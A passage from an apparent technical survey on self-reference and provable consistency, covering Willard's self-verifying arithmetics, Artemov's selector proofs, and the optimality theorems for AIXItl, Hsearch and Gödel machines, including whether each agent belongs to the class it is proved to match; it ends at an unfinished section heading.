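These systems give up the assumption that numbers keep getting larger. PA proves that any two numbers have a sum and a product. Willard replaces addition and multiplication with subtraction, division and five other functions, none of which gives a result larger than its largest input. His systems can still express "x + y = z" as a relation between three numbers. They also prove, in translated form, every theorem of PA stating that all numbers have some checkable property. But the weakest of them do not prove that for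 every x and y there is a z with x + y = z, or that every number has a successor.

How much arithmetic a system must give up to prove its own consistency depends on what counts as a proof. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, compares two kinds. With ordinary proofs, which use modus ponens, some systems can prove their own consistency if they do not assume that successors, sums or products always exist. Robert Solovay, building on work by Pudlák and others, showed that a consistent system cannot do this if it assumes that every number has a successor and has the basic laws of addition and multiplication as relations.

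The other kind of proof is a semantic tableau, which breaks a sentence into parts to look for a counterexample. It has no modus ponens, so one cannot prove a lemma and then use it. Some systems that assume successors and sums always exist can prove that no tableau leads from their axioms to a contradiction, but natural systems that also assume products always exist cannot.

The size of numbers matters partly because Löb's argument builds new proofs out of old ones. D2 joins two proofs into a longer one, whose code is roughly the product of the old codes even under an economical coding. A system that does not prove that any two numbers have a product may be unable to prove that the joined proof has a code. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Solovay's result shows that giving up products is not enough when the proofs are ordinary ones.

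Willard's systems also have a restricted form of reflection. If such a system proves that all numbers have some property, it can infer from the existence of the proof that all numbers up to x have it, for any x that is not too close to the largest number there might be. (In one version, there must be a number greater than x + 1.) It cannot in general infer that all numbers have the property. For sentences of the form "some number has this checkable property", no restriction is needed, and the system has the full principle that if it proves the sentence, the sentence is true. Applied to 0 = 1, this principle implies that the system is consistent. Willard also proved that even systems that do not assume every number has a successor cannot have the full principle for sentences of the form "all numbers have this checkable property".

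These are real exceptions to the usual form of Gödel's theorem, but they provide little reassurance. Each system proves its own consistency because Willard made that consistency an axiom, and he had to show from outside the system that adding the axiom doesn't make it inconsistent. He describes the axiom as something like an instinctive faith, which falls short of a proof. The systems also give up a lot. A program reasoning in the weakest of them could not prove that a counter can always go up by one.

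### Artemov's argument that PA proves its own consistency

Sergei Artemov leaves PA unchanged but disputes that Con(PA) is the right way to state its consistency. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) starts from Hilbert's idea of a consistency proof, which is an operation that shows any given derivation to be free of contradictions, together with a proof that the operation always succeeds. On this view, the consistency of PA is a scheme, the infinite list of sentences "0 is not a proof of 0 = 1", "1 is not a proof of 0 = 1" and so on.

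Artemov counts a scheme as proved in PA if there is a computable function s, the selector, that turns each n into a proof in PA of the nth sentence, and if PA proves that s always succeeds. For consistency, PA has to prove:

for every x, s(x) is a proof of "x is not a proof of 0 = 1".

His selector uses the partial truth formulas. Given a derivation D, it finds a level n that covers every formula in D. It then writes out a proof that every line of D satisfies Trₙ and that 0 = 1 does not, so 0 = 1 is not a line of D. PA can prove that this procedure always yields a correct proof.

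Mathematicians often reason this way. To show that PA proves X → ¬¬X for every formula X, they explain how to build the derivation for any given X. In 2021, Moshe Vardi asked Artemov about a simpler example, which concerns consistency. It starts with PA, adds Con(PA) as an axiom, then adds the consistency of the resulting system, and continues forever. Any derivation in the final system uses only finitely many of the added axioms, so it belongs to some stage, and the next axiom states that this stage is consistent. Vardi asked what was wrong with this argument as a proof, within the final system, of that system's own consistency. Artemov answered that it is a valid selector proof, but it does not prove the single sentence that Gödel's theorem is about.

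The same is true of his result for PA. He accepts Gödel's theorem and does not claim that PA proves Con(PA), so the dispute is over whether Con(PA) or the scheme expresses the consistency of PA.

Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues for the scheme. Adding all its sentences to PA yields no new theorems, since PA already proves each of them, whereas adding Con(PA) does. He explains the difference with nonstandard models, which satisfy all the axioms of PA but contain, besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, objects larger than all of these. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), some model contains an object c that satisfies the formula "c codes a proof of 0 = 1". No actual derivation has c as its code, so in Artemov's view c has no bearing on whether PA is consistent.

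In *Forward*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2019) thought that results of this kind had long been known. Chow also objected that Con(PA) is a string of symbols and does not state anything about nonstandard codes. Artemov (2019), in a reply with the same title, insisted that a formal sentence has an exact semantics that logicians must take into account.

In his 2025 paper, Artemov formalises "every sentence in the scheme is true", using a truth formula for simple sentences, and shows that PA proves this statement equivalent to Con(PA). So PA does not prove that every sentence in the scheme is true, although it does prove that every sentence in the scheme has a proof in PA. It would need a reflection principle to infer that the sentences are true from the fact that they have proofs.

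Artemov himself shows that the definition of a selector proof is also easy to satisfy. One such selector first checks whether x is a proof of 0 = 1. If it is not, the selector writes out the check. If it is, the selector copies x and derives "x is not a proof of 0 = 1" from the contradiction. PA proves that this always works. This is Weaver's argument with the proofs written out, and it would succeed even if PA were inconsistent.

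Artemov rejects this selector as a fake, but his own construction also works whether or not the system is consistent. He extends it to every system that contains PA, so PA plus "not Con(PA)" has both a selector proof of its own consistency and a one-line proof that it is inconsistent.

Artemov answers that the formal proof was never meant to convince anyone by itself. An ordinary mathematical argument has to establish consistency first, and formalising it in PA then certifies that it uses no assumptions beyond those of PA. This is a reasonable account of what Hilbert wanted, but it relies on the informal argument to convince people, and Artemov grants that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust the system.

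Unlike Weaver's "T can prove", the selector s lets one compute a proof s(n) for any given n and check it. Artemov complained that Heck had analysed the statement "for every n, T proves that n is not a proof of 0 = 1", which Artemov had not proposed. To get an actual proof for a given n from that statement, one has to trust that T is right about such a proof existing.

PA also cannot provide a selector for every true scheme. In 2019, Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). If it had one, PA would prove "for every x, PA proves that x is not a proof of PA's inconsistency". Now suppose, reasoning in PA, that some x is such a proof. Since PA can check proofs, it would prove both that x is such a proof and that it is not, so PA would be inconsistent. PA would therefore prove "if PA proves its own inconsistency,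 then PA is inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove its own inconsistency, which it does not do if it is sound.

Gödel's theorem still restricts the selector for PA itself. If all the proofs s(n) used axioms from one finite fragment, PA could prove that the fragment's conclusions are true and would then prove Con(PA). So the proofs together must use infinitely many of PA's axioms.

Freund (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, doubts that the scheme gives Hilbert what he wanted. Freund reads Hilbert as wanting to show that whenever PA proves a statement of the form "all numbers have this checkable property", the statement is true. Con(PA) implies this, as in the example of Goldbach's conjecture. The scheme does not, because within PA a counterexample might be nonstandard. Hilbert also wanted the proof to come from a system weaker than PA. But for a weaker system T, Con(T) is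 typically one of the theorems of PA that T would have to show are true. T would then prove Con(T), which Gödel's theorem rules out whatever we take Con(T) to mean.

In the 2026 survey, Artemov concludes that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to artificial intelligence that verifies itself. The result does let a program take any derivation it has and prove that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1, but the program could already check this by reading the last line. A program deciding whether to rely on derivations that a successor will find next year does not yet have those derivations to give to the selector. It needs a single statement that covers all of them, and PA does not prove that statement.

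## Three constructions that act only on proofs

An agent with no general guarantee for its future proofs can still act on the proofs it has already found. Three theoretical programs work this way. AIXItl chooses actions, Hsearch chooses among programs that compute the same function, and the Gödel machine chooses rewrites of its own code. Each has an optimality theorem, but "optimal" means something different in each.

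### Policies, environments and AIXI

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle the agent performs an action, and the environment returns a perception, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and perceptions so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history, and an environment is a rule that picks the next perception. Both can be programs. (A random environment is a probability distribution over such programs.)

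If the agent knew its environment, the best policy would be the one that collects the most reward up to some last cycle, the horizon. In an unknown environment, the agent can only maximise expected reward, which is a weighted average over the possible environments. Hutter gives an example of two environments where the first action decides whether every later reward is 1 or 0, but the action that brings 1s in one environment brings 0s in the other. No policy does well in both, so the agent has to choose based on the weights.

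AIXI is an ideal agent that gives some weight to every computable environment. An environment program q that is len(q) bits long gets the weight 2^(−len(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. This assignment is AIXI's universal prior, and it goes back to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. After a history h, only the programs that would have produced the perceptions in h remain in play. The value of a policy p is then

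V(p | h) = the sum, over the remaining q, of 2^(−len(q)) × (the reward p would collect in q from now to the horizon).

Dividing this sum by the total remaining weight would make it a true average but would not change which policy has the highest value. AIXI takes the first action of that policy.

Suppose only two environment programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12, with weights 1/1024 and 1/4096. One action brings a reward of 3 in the shorter environment and nothing in the longer one, while another brings nothing in the shorter and 10 in the longer. The actions' weighted values are 12/4096 and 10/4096, so AIXI takes the first. If the next perception rules out the shorter program, only the longer one affects AIXI's choices from then on.

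AIXI is uncomputable because the sum runs over all programs, including those that never print another perception, and no algorithm can identify all of these. One can approximate V from below by running the environment programs for longer and longer and adding each one's contribution when it produces output. AIXI's choices are harder to approximate. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI, as usually defined for an unlimited lifetime, is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's action. One reason is that two actions can have exactly the same value, and such ties are hard to detect. An agent that only has to come within some small ε of the best value avoids this problem. Leike and Hutter obtained a limit-computable agent of this kind by using a different definition of value over an unlimited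 lifetime. Even then, one could not tell from the guesses when they had settled.

### AIXItl: following the highest proven claim

Hutter obtained a computable agent, AIXItl, by restricting the candidates to programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. In outline, its algorithm, p\*, runs all the candidates in every cycle and copies the best one.

It would have been simpler to restrict the environments, giving weight only to environment programs within some bounds on length and time, and then compute AIXI's choice by brute force. Hutter rejected this because the resulting agent is only sure to do better than other brute-force planners. In chess, for example, it would outdo players that search the whole tree of moves, but such players are very poor when given a reasonable amount of time.

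Comparing programs instead requires some way to recognise the best one, since V(p | h) is uncomputable. In Hutter's solution, each candidate prints an action and a claimed reward w in every cycle, where w is a claim about the candidate's own value V(p | h). The agent p\* takes the action printed by the candidate with the highest w.

A program that printed "one billion" in every cycle would then always win. To exclude such programs, p\* considers only those that provably never overrate themselves. This condition is VA(p), short for "p is a valid approximation":

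VA(p) is the statement that, for every cycle and every history h up to that cycle, if p responds to h with the claim w, then w ≤ V(p | h).

The condition covers infinitely many histories, so no series of tests can establish it. It includes histories in which p would have chosen different earlier actions, because p\* may have been following other programs until then. The condition forbids a program from claiming more than its value but not less, so if rewards are never negative, a program that always claims 0 satisfies VA(p) trivially.

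T can also prove VA(p) for some useful programs. Since V can be approximated from below, a program can run the environment programs for a fixed number of steps, plan using those that have responded, and claim only the reward they contribute. Environments that respond later can only add to the total. As the number of steps increases, Hutter gets a sequence of programs whose claims approach the highest value any policy could have. The condition also allows programs that justify each claim during the cycle and claim 0 when they cannot. Hutter sees no difficulty in proving VA(p) for these, though the difficulty depends on how they check their claims.

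The algorithm has a setup phase, which p\* goes through once:

1. Write out every string of l_P bits and check whether it codes a proof in T of VA(p) for some program p. Keep the programs for which it does.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If it has not printed a claim and an action within t steps of a cycle, stop it and record a claim of 0 with an arbitrary action.

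After that, p\* repeats the following steps in every cycle:

4. Give each remaining program the history so far and let it run. It can reuse its work from earlier cycles.
5. Find the program with the highest claim.
6. Perform that program's action.
7. Receive the next perception, add it to the history and return to step 4.

For example, if one program claims 0.002 and recommends going left, another claims 0.003 and recommends going right, and a third runs out of time, p\* goes right. In the next cycle, the program that recommended left may make the higher claim, and p\* will then follow it from the position the earlier move led to. Hutter notes that this can be awkward, as it is for a chess player who takes over someone else's game halfway through.

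### What the theorem about AIXItl guarantees

The theorem compares programs using what Hutter calls the effective intelligence order. A program p is effectively at least as intelligent as p′ if, in every cycle and for every history, p claims at least as much reward as p′. In this comparison, p\* claims the same reward as the program it is following.

The theorem states that p\* is effectively at least as intelligent as every program p that meets three conditions:

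- p is at most l bits long;
- p takes at most t steps per cycle;
- T has a proof of VA(p) that is at most l_P bits long.

The proof is that every program meeting the conditions passes the setup phase. In every cycle, p\* compares the claims of all programs that passed and picks the highest.

Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps, because there are about 2^l candidates to run. If l is 100 bits, which is a very short program of about a dozen characters of text, and t is one million, that is on the order of 10^36 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 billion years for a single cycle, roughly three times the age of the universe.

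The setup phase takes on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, since there are 2^(l_P) strings to check and each check takes about l_P² steps. (Hutter's earlier report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gave l_P × 2^(l_P), which makes no practical difference.) The bound l_P has to be much larger than l, because a proof of VA(p) contains the text of p. With l_P = 1000, the setup takes about 10^307 steps. The code of p\* is short, because it consists of a fixed part and the three bounds.

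The theorem ranks programs by the reward they claim, so it can rank a worse program above a better one. For example, one chess program might win every game but always claim 0, while another plays badly but has a proven claim of 0.001. Under this ranking, the bad player is effectively more intelligent than the good one, and p\* will follow it. The theorem still holds, because p\* matches or beats both claims.

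Hutter acknowledges that p\* is superior only to programs that justify their actions with high claims. He doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a program could find good actions without justifying them somehow, but he grants that doing so might not yield a usable estimate of V in a reasonable time. He also expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's "in some sense" as the three bounds grow, though neither expectation is part of the theorem.

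If T is sound, the theorem implies that the program p\* follows has an actual value at least as high as its claim, and therefore at least as high as the claim of any other candidate. This is the value of following that program from now until the horizon, but p\* may switch to another program in the next cycle.

Consistency of T would not be enough to prevent a candidate from overrating itself. A consistent T cannot prove a statement that a finite computation can refute, but a claim that is too high may have no such refutation, because V is only known from below and more environment programs may still respond. Suppose T is PA with the false axiom "not Con(PA)", and consider an environment program that searches for a contradiction in PA and then gives the maximum reward in every cycle. The search never ends, so the program contributes nothing to the value of any policy. T nevertheless proves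 that the search ends, and therefore that the program's rewards count towards V. A candidate could then claim a close estimate of its true value plus these imaginary rewards in the first cycle, and claim 0 in every later cycle. It would overrate itself even though T would have a correct proof that it does not.

### Hsearch: running the fastest program proved equivalent

Hsearch deals with running time. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) takes a program p0, which may be slow, and constructs an algorithm M that computes the same results. On large inputs, M is almost as fast as any program that T can prove equivalent to p0.

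An older method, from Leonid Levin in 1973, runs all programs in parallel and gives each n-bit program a share 2^(−n) of the time. It stops when a program prints an answer that passes a check. It therefore needs a quick way to check answers, which exists for some tasks, such as factoring a number, but not for all. It also multiplies the running time of an n-bit program by about 2^n. M avoids both problems by searching for proofs about programs. If T proves that p always gives the same result as p0, M does not need to check p's answers.

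M looks for pairs consisting of a program p and a second program b, where b computes an upper limit on the running time of p. Given an input x, M runs three processes at once:

- Process A gets 10% of the time. It goes through all proofs in T, looking for those that end in the statement "for every input y, p gives the same result as p0, and p takes at most b(y) steps". Whenever it finds one, it adds the pair (p, b) to a list.
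- Process B also gets 10%. It computes the time limit b(x) for every pair on the list, in parallel, with larger shares of time for shorter pairs. It keeps a record of the program with the lowest limit found so far.
- Process C gets 80%. It runs the program that currently has the lowest limit for 1 step, then starts again with a budget of 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, each time with whichever program is best at that point. When a program finishes, C prints its result and stops everything.

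At the start the best program is p0 itself, so M has something to run before A finds any proof.

Hutter's theorem holds for every pair (p, b) about which T proves the required statement. On any input x, M takes at most

5 × b(x) + d × (the time needed to compute b(x)) + c

steps, where d and c depend on the pair but not on x. M does not need to be given p, b or the proof.

The factor of 5 comes from process C. Once B has computed b(x), C will succeed by the time its budget exceeds b(x), and the first budget to do so is at most 2 × b(x). All the budgets up to that point add up to less than twice the last one, so C takes at most 4 × b(x) steps. Since C gets 80% of the time, this becomes 5 × b(x). Giving C a larger share can bring the factor close to 4, but it makes the constants larger. Hutter could not get the factor below 4 in this paper.

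The constant d covers the small share of time that B gives to each pair. It equals 40 × 2^n, where n is the combined length of p and b in bits, so a combined length of 500 bits makes d about 10^152. The constant c covers the search for the proof, and for a proof of m bits it is on the order of 40 × 2^(m+1) × m². A proof of 1000 bits makes c about 10^309. If b(x) is quick to compute, the term 5 × b(x) eventually outweighs both constants as the input grows, but only when the run takes more than 10^309 steps, which no computer could ever carry out.

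Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The usual method takes about 2n³ steps, and some known methods take a constant times n^2.81. Nobody knows whether some method takes only a constant times n² log n. If there is one, and T can prove that it works and meets this limit, then M already runs within five times that limit plus a constant, even though nobody has discovered the method.

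Some programs have no time limit that is quick to compute. For these, b can run p and count the steps. Computing b(x) then takes about as long as running p, so the theorem's bound becomes (5 + d) times the running time of p, plus c. Because d is 10^152, the theorem is much weaker in such cases.

Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program, because every program for them has a much faster rival. This does not contradict Hutter's theorem, because M ignores programs without a proof and the constants differ for each rival. M consists of p0 and a fixed amount of code for the three processes, so if p0 is the shortest program that provably computes some function, M is only slightly longer. By Hutter's theorem, M is also nearly as fast on large inputs as any provable rival. A longer rival can therefore save a constant factor and a fixed number of steps, but it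 cannot improve the rate at which the running time grows.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) proposes a simpler algorithm that searches through proofs the way Levin searched through programs. The paper gives its running time as b(x) times a factor that grows with the square of the proof's length, with no large additive constant. But the analysis assumes that the search ends by time b(x), and the algorithm does not look at a proof of m bits until its time budget has reached 2^m. For inputs that the fast program could handle sooner, the algorithm must still spend the time needed to find the proof.

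M depends less on T than AIXItl does. If p0 halts on every input, M gives correct answers as long as T is consistent. Suppose T proves the required statement about p and b, and b(x) is 1000. T can prove the result of any finite computation, so it proves that b(x) is 1000 and therefore that p finishes on x within 1000 steps. If p actually ran longer, T would prove that too and be inconsistent. Likewise, if p and p0 printed different results for x, T would prove both that the results differ and that they agree. M's answers therefore stay correct even if T proves falsehoods about other matters.

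This argument fails if p0 runs forever on some input. Let p0 search for a contradiction in PA and print 1 when it finds one, and let T again be PA with "not Con(PA)" as an axiom. T proves that p0 always eventually prints 1, so it proves p0 equivalent to a program that prints 1 immediately. M will then print 1, although p0 never prints anything. To exclude such cases, T must be sound about the equivalences it proves.

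### The Gödel machine: rewriting itself after a proof

AIXItl and Hsearch always search for proofs in the same way, even if it is slow. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs.

The machine's initial software has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm. A proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the whole software that provably increases the machine's utility. Utility is typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life, but the machine can use any goal that T can express.

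T needs more than arithmetic for this purpose. Schmidhuber lists six kinds of axiom, which describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, what rewards and costs follow from which events, what the machine's designers know about the environment, the standard principles of arithmetic and probability, what the machine's memory contained at the start, and how to calculate utility. The initial memory includes the software, and therefore the proof searcher and the axioms themselves. A program can contain instructions for printing its own text, so this is not circular. Because the axioms describe the initial software, T can prove theorems about the program that is searching for proofs in T.

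The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs, rather than going through all proofs in order of length. A proof technique can extend its proof only through fixed instructions, which add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record what a part of the memory currently contains. The last kind lets the machine use its observations as premises. Because the instructions add only lines that the rules allow, the machine does not need to check finished proofs separately.

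The searcher works in phases. In each phase it doubles the total time and divides it among the proof techniques according to fixed probabilities, with larger shares for shorter techniques. If some technique would find proofs for a family of tasks in a certain time, the searcher takes at most that time multiplied by a constant, which is one divided by the technique's probability. With ten possible instructions, all equally likely, a technique that is 50 instructions long has a constant of 10^50. Schmidhuber accepts this as a starting point because the machine can later replace its searcher if it proves that the change is worthwhile.

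A proof technique may also write a program called switchprog, which would carry out the rewrite. The machine runs switchprog only when it has a proof of the target theorem:

(utility if the machine starts switchprog at time t₁) > (utility if the machine keeps its present software at time t₁).

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future, because the machine needs time to recognise the theorem and hand over control. If t₁ has already passed when the machine finishes checking, it does not switch. Schmidhuber also describes a version with ≥ in place of >, which allows any rewrite that provably does no harm.

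The proof does not have to include the value of either side. It may be easy to show, for example, that making part of the searcher twice as fast is worth the few steps that the change takes. Schmidhuber's other example uses AIXItl as the initial problem solver. In an environment that gives a reward for each lever press, a short proof can show that the machine does better to interrupt AIXItl's immense setup phase and start pressing.

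### In what sense a proved rewrite is globally optimal

Under Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the machine executes a switchprog after proving the target theorem, doing so has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. This result is meant to rule out the possibility that the machine takes the first small improvement it finds and so misses a larger one.

The theorem follows because the right-hand side of the target theorem includes the gains from any rewrites the machine would make later. It is the utility of keeping the present software, which means continuing to search. Suppose the machine's total utility would be 100 if it never changed, but 150 if it kept its present software, because it would find a rewrite tomorrow. Today it finds a different rewrite that would bring the total to 110 and end the search. The target theorem for today's rewrite is false,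 because 110 is less than 150. If today's rewrite kept the search going and led to a total of 160, the target theorem would be true.

So "globally optimal" means better than whatever the present software would go on to do. The comparison does not include a rewrite worth 1000 that the present searcher would never find. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never prove a target theorem, so it keeps its initial problem solver forever.

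Schmidhuber also argues that a proof of the target theorem covers all later rewrites that the present one makes possible, so the machine needs no further levels of proof about how it improves its way of improving. The theorem does cover those rewrites, because both sides of it depend on what the machine will do for the rest of its life. This also makes the theorem hard to prove, since a proof in T must compare two futures in which the machine may act on proofs in T that it has not yet found.

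The global optimality theorem assumes that T is consistent. Schmidhuber argues that, if it is, the searcher could not have proved that the current switchprog was the best choice unless it was. But this follows only if T is also sound, because a consistent system can prove false statements. For example, a machine with "not Con(PA)" among its axioms could prove the target theorem for a switchprog that trades all its future income for a larger prize, payable when a search for a contradiction in PA ends. The search would never end, so the machine would never receive the prize.

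The axioms about hardware and the environment must also be true of the actual machine and its surroundings, which mathematics cannot establish. If they describe a different processor from the one the machine runs on, a flawless proof can still lead to a harmful rewrite.

The three constructions therefore need different things from T:

| | AIXItl | Hsearch | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a proof | VA(p): p never claims more than its expected reward | p gives the same results as p0 and takes at most b(y) steps on every input y | Switching to the new software has higher utility than keeping the old |
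| Candidates | Programs of at most l bits and t steps per cycle, with proofs of at most l_P bits | All programs, with proofs of any length | Any rewrite that the proof searcher comes up with |
| Formal system | A fixed T that can describe programs and AIXI's prior | A fixed T that can describe programs and their running times | A T with axioms about the machine, its software, its environment and its utility, which a rewrite may change |
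| Sense of "optimal" | Claims at least as much reward as any candidate, for every history | At most about 5 times the proven time limit of any candidate, plus large constants | Better than waiting for the present software to find an alternative |
| What T must be like | Sound about VA(p), if the claims are to reflect real value | Consistent if p0 always halts; otherwise sound about equivalence to p0 | Sound about target theorems, with true axioms about the machine and the environment |

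## Whether a proof-based agent belongs to the class it is proved to match or beat

Hutter's two optimality theorems compare an agent with every program that has a certain kind of proof. The agents, M and p\*, are also programs, but neither meets the conditions of its own theorem. M doesn't because of Gödel's second theorem. p\* doesn't mainly because of its computing time, and Gödel's theorem is less of an obstacle than one might expect. The Gödel machine is not compared with a class of programs, so the question takes a different form for it.

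### Hsearch: a proof that M is correct would prove Con(T)

In his 2002 paper, Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with the observation that T cannot prove M equivalent to p0. His one-sentence explanation is that a formal proof of M's correctness would prove that T is consistent. For details, he cites Juris Hartmanis's 1979 work on a related case.

The observation corrects a claim in Hutter's *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (2000) that some program, M, is nearly the fastest, nearly the shortest and provably equivalent to p0. M is built around the shortest program with a proof of equivalence to p0. The 2002 version of the theorem drops the word "provably". M is still only slightly longer than the shortest program that T can prove correct, but T cannot prove M correct.

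Hutter does not spell out the steps, but we can supply them by tracing a run of M, assuming that T is inconsistent. Let w be a program that stops immediately without printing anything, and let b be a program that prints 0 for every input.

1. An inconsistent T proves everything, so process A eventually finds a "proof" that w gives the same results as p0 and takes at most b(y) = 0 steps. It adds the pair (w, b) to the list. A never looks at the input x, so this takes the same number of steps for every x.
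2. Process B computes b(x), gets 0 and records w as the best program, since no time limit can be lower.
3. Process C runs w as soon as it starts its next budget. Since w stops without printing anything, M's answer is blank.
4. Let N be a number of steps that is enough for all this on any input. If the correct answer to x has more than N symbols, no program that M ran could have written it out in time. M's answer to x is therefore wrong, whether it came from w or from a program that finished earlier.

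Step 4 requires a p0 whose answers get longer without limit. Matrix multiplication qualifies, because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries. A slow p0 would not be enough, because M might already have found a faster correct program.

The one-sentence argument has a gap because step 2 does not quite match the published algorithm, in which B replaces the best program only when it finds a strictly lower limit. An inconsistent T also "proves" that many other programs take 0 steps, and whichever of them B deals with first stays in place for the rest of the run. That program could be p0, in which case M would keep running it and print correct answers even though T was inconsistent, unless a wrong program had already finished. Whether this happens depends on the exact order in which A goes through the proofs.

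A small change to M closes this gap. When two programs have the same time limit, M can choose the one that comes first in a fixed list of all programs, with w at the top. C still always runs a program with the lowest limit found so far, so Hutter's bound on M's running time is unchanged.

With this rule, the four steps show that if T is inconsistent, M gives a wrong answer to some input. This reasoning is elementary enough to formalize in T, so T proves "if M always gives the same results as p0, then Con(T)". If T also proved that M always gives the same results as p0, it would prove Con(T), which a consistent T cannot do. M is therefore outside the class of programs that its theorem covers.

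M's answers are correct if T is consistent and p0 always halts, and T can prove this too. So if T proves that p0 always halts, it also proves that M is equivalent to p0 if and only if Con(T) holds. Con(T) is then the only extra assumption T needs to prove the equivalence.

### Versions of M that T can prove correct

Let M_m be a version of M in which process A stops after checking all proofs of up to m bits. Only finitely many pairs can then get onto the list. T can prove which pairs these are, and the proof that A found for each one is a proof in T. If T also proves that p0 always halts, then T proves M_m equivalent to p0. This works for every m, so every M_m belongs to the class, although M does not.

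For any single rival p, one of these versions is good enough. If the proof about p has m bits, M_m finds it as quickly as M does and meets the same time bound. But T cannot prove the general statement that M_m is correct for every m. When M halts on an input, it has checked only finitely many proofs, so it gives the same answer as M_m for a large enough m. The general statement would therefore imply that M never gives a wrong answer, and Con(T) would follow.

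So a program that replaces p0 only after proving in T that the replacement is correct could install M_m for any m, but not M. It could accept M for inputs up to some fixed size, because T can check M's answers to those one by one.

### AIXItl takes too long to be one of its own candidates

Of the three conditions in the theorem about AIXItl, the length limit is easy for p\* to meet. The code of p\* consists of a fixed part and the three bounds, and the number of bits needed to write the bounds grows only with their logarithms. Once l is large enough to hold the fixed part, p\* fits.

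Running even two candidates that each use all t steps allowed per cycle would put p\* over that limit, and in general p\* has to run about 2^l candidates. If p\* were on its own list of candidates, its timer would stop it and record a claim of 0.

Hutter writes that the best conceivable result would be an agent that needs at most t steps per cycle and is at least as intelligent as every program with the same limit. He suspects that no such agent exists, by analogy with probability theory, where no computable measure dominates all the other computable ones.

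An agent that belongs to its own class is easy to define. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, describe one such proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. It takes the set of all policies of at most l bits, which a given machine can run, and defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected reward. But finding that policy takes far more computation than the policy itself is allowed to use. Orseau and Ring's agent leaves this search to something outside it, whereas p\* does its own searching and spends computation on it in every cycle.

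### How p\* can overrate itself

Even with unlimited time, p\* would still have to satisfy VA(p\*), the condition that it never claims more than its value. It might not, even if all its candidates are truthful.

Suppose an environment has two cycles and, for simplicity, is known, so a policy's value is just the reward it will collect. Nothing the agent does in cycle 1 matters. In cycle 2, the left button gives a reward of 10 and the right button gives 1. Candidate p always presses left, and candidate q always presses right.

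| | Claim in cycle 1 | Claim in cycle 2 | Button pressed in cycle 2 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 10 | 0 | left | 10 |
| q | 0 | 1 | right | 1 |
| p\* | 10 (from p) | 1 (from q) | right | 1 |

Neither p nor q ever claims more than its value. In cycle 2, p claims 0 although its value is 10, which VA(p) allows. But p\* follows p in cycle 1, claiming 10, and switches to q in cycle 2, when q's claim of 1 is the highest. It earns 1 after claiming 10, so VA(p\*) is false, and a sound T contains no proof of it, however long.

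In a large set of candidates, some other program might press left in cycle 2 and claim 10 for it, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this. The problem also differs from that of the chess player who takes over someone else's game, because p could have finished what it began, but p\* abandoned it.

The timer can have a similar effect without any switching. The algorithm looks for a proof of VA(p) for the program p as written and adds the timer only afterwards. Suppose p claims 10 in cycle 1, which is correct if p runs without a timer, but p needs more than t steps in cycle 2 to work out which button to press. Because p\* always runs p with the timer, p is stopped in cycle 2, p\* presses an arbitrary button, and the reward of 10 may never arrive.

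### A condition that prevents this

Both failures disappear if p\* accepts only candidates whose claim, for every history, is at most the expected reward of the current cycle plus the expected value of the candidate's own next claim. After the last cycle, the next claim counts as 0. In the example, p fails this no-drop condition because it claims 10 in cycle 1, receives nothing in that cycle and then claims 0.

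Written with AIXI's weights, the condition for a program that responds to history h with claim w(h) and action a is

w(h) ≤ the sum, over the perceptions x that could come next, of [weight(x) × reward(x) + w(h, a, x)].

The term weight(x) is the total weight of the remaining environment programs that would output x in response to a. The next claims w(h, a, x) are not weighted again because they already include the weights, as the values V do.

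If the last cycle is fixed in advance, a program that satisfies the no-drop condition never overrates itself. The proof works backwards from the last cycle, where the condition limits the program's claim to the expected reward of that cycle, which is the program's value. In the cycle before that, the claim is at most the expected reward plus the expected next claim. Since the next claim is at most the next value, the present claim is at most the present value. The same step works for every earlier cycle.

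If every candidate satisfies the no-drop condition, p\* also satisfies it and so never overrates itself, however often it switches between candidates. At any history, p\* copies the claim and the action of some candidate p. Because p satisfies the condition, that claim is at most the expected reward of the current cycle plus p's expected next claim. In the next cycle, p\* copies the highest claim of any candidate, which is at least as high as p's. So the claim of p\* is at most the expected reward of the current cycle plus its own expected next claim.

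This repair requires the setup phase to search for proofs that a program satisfies the no-drop condition with its timer in place. This excludes some truthful programs, such as p in the example, but leaves useful ones, such as Hutter's programs that plan with the environment programs that respond in time. Those can meet the condition if they use one fixed list of environments and one fixed time limit, because each claim is then by construction the reward computed for the current cycle plus the program's own next claim.

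### How long a proof about p\* would have to be

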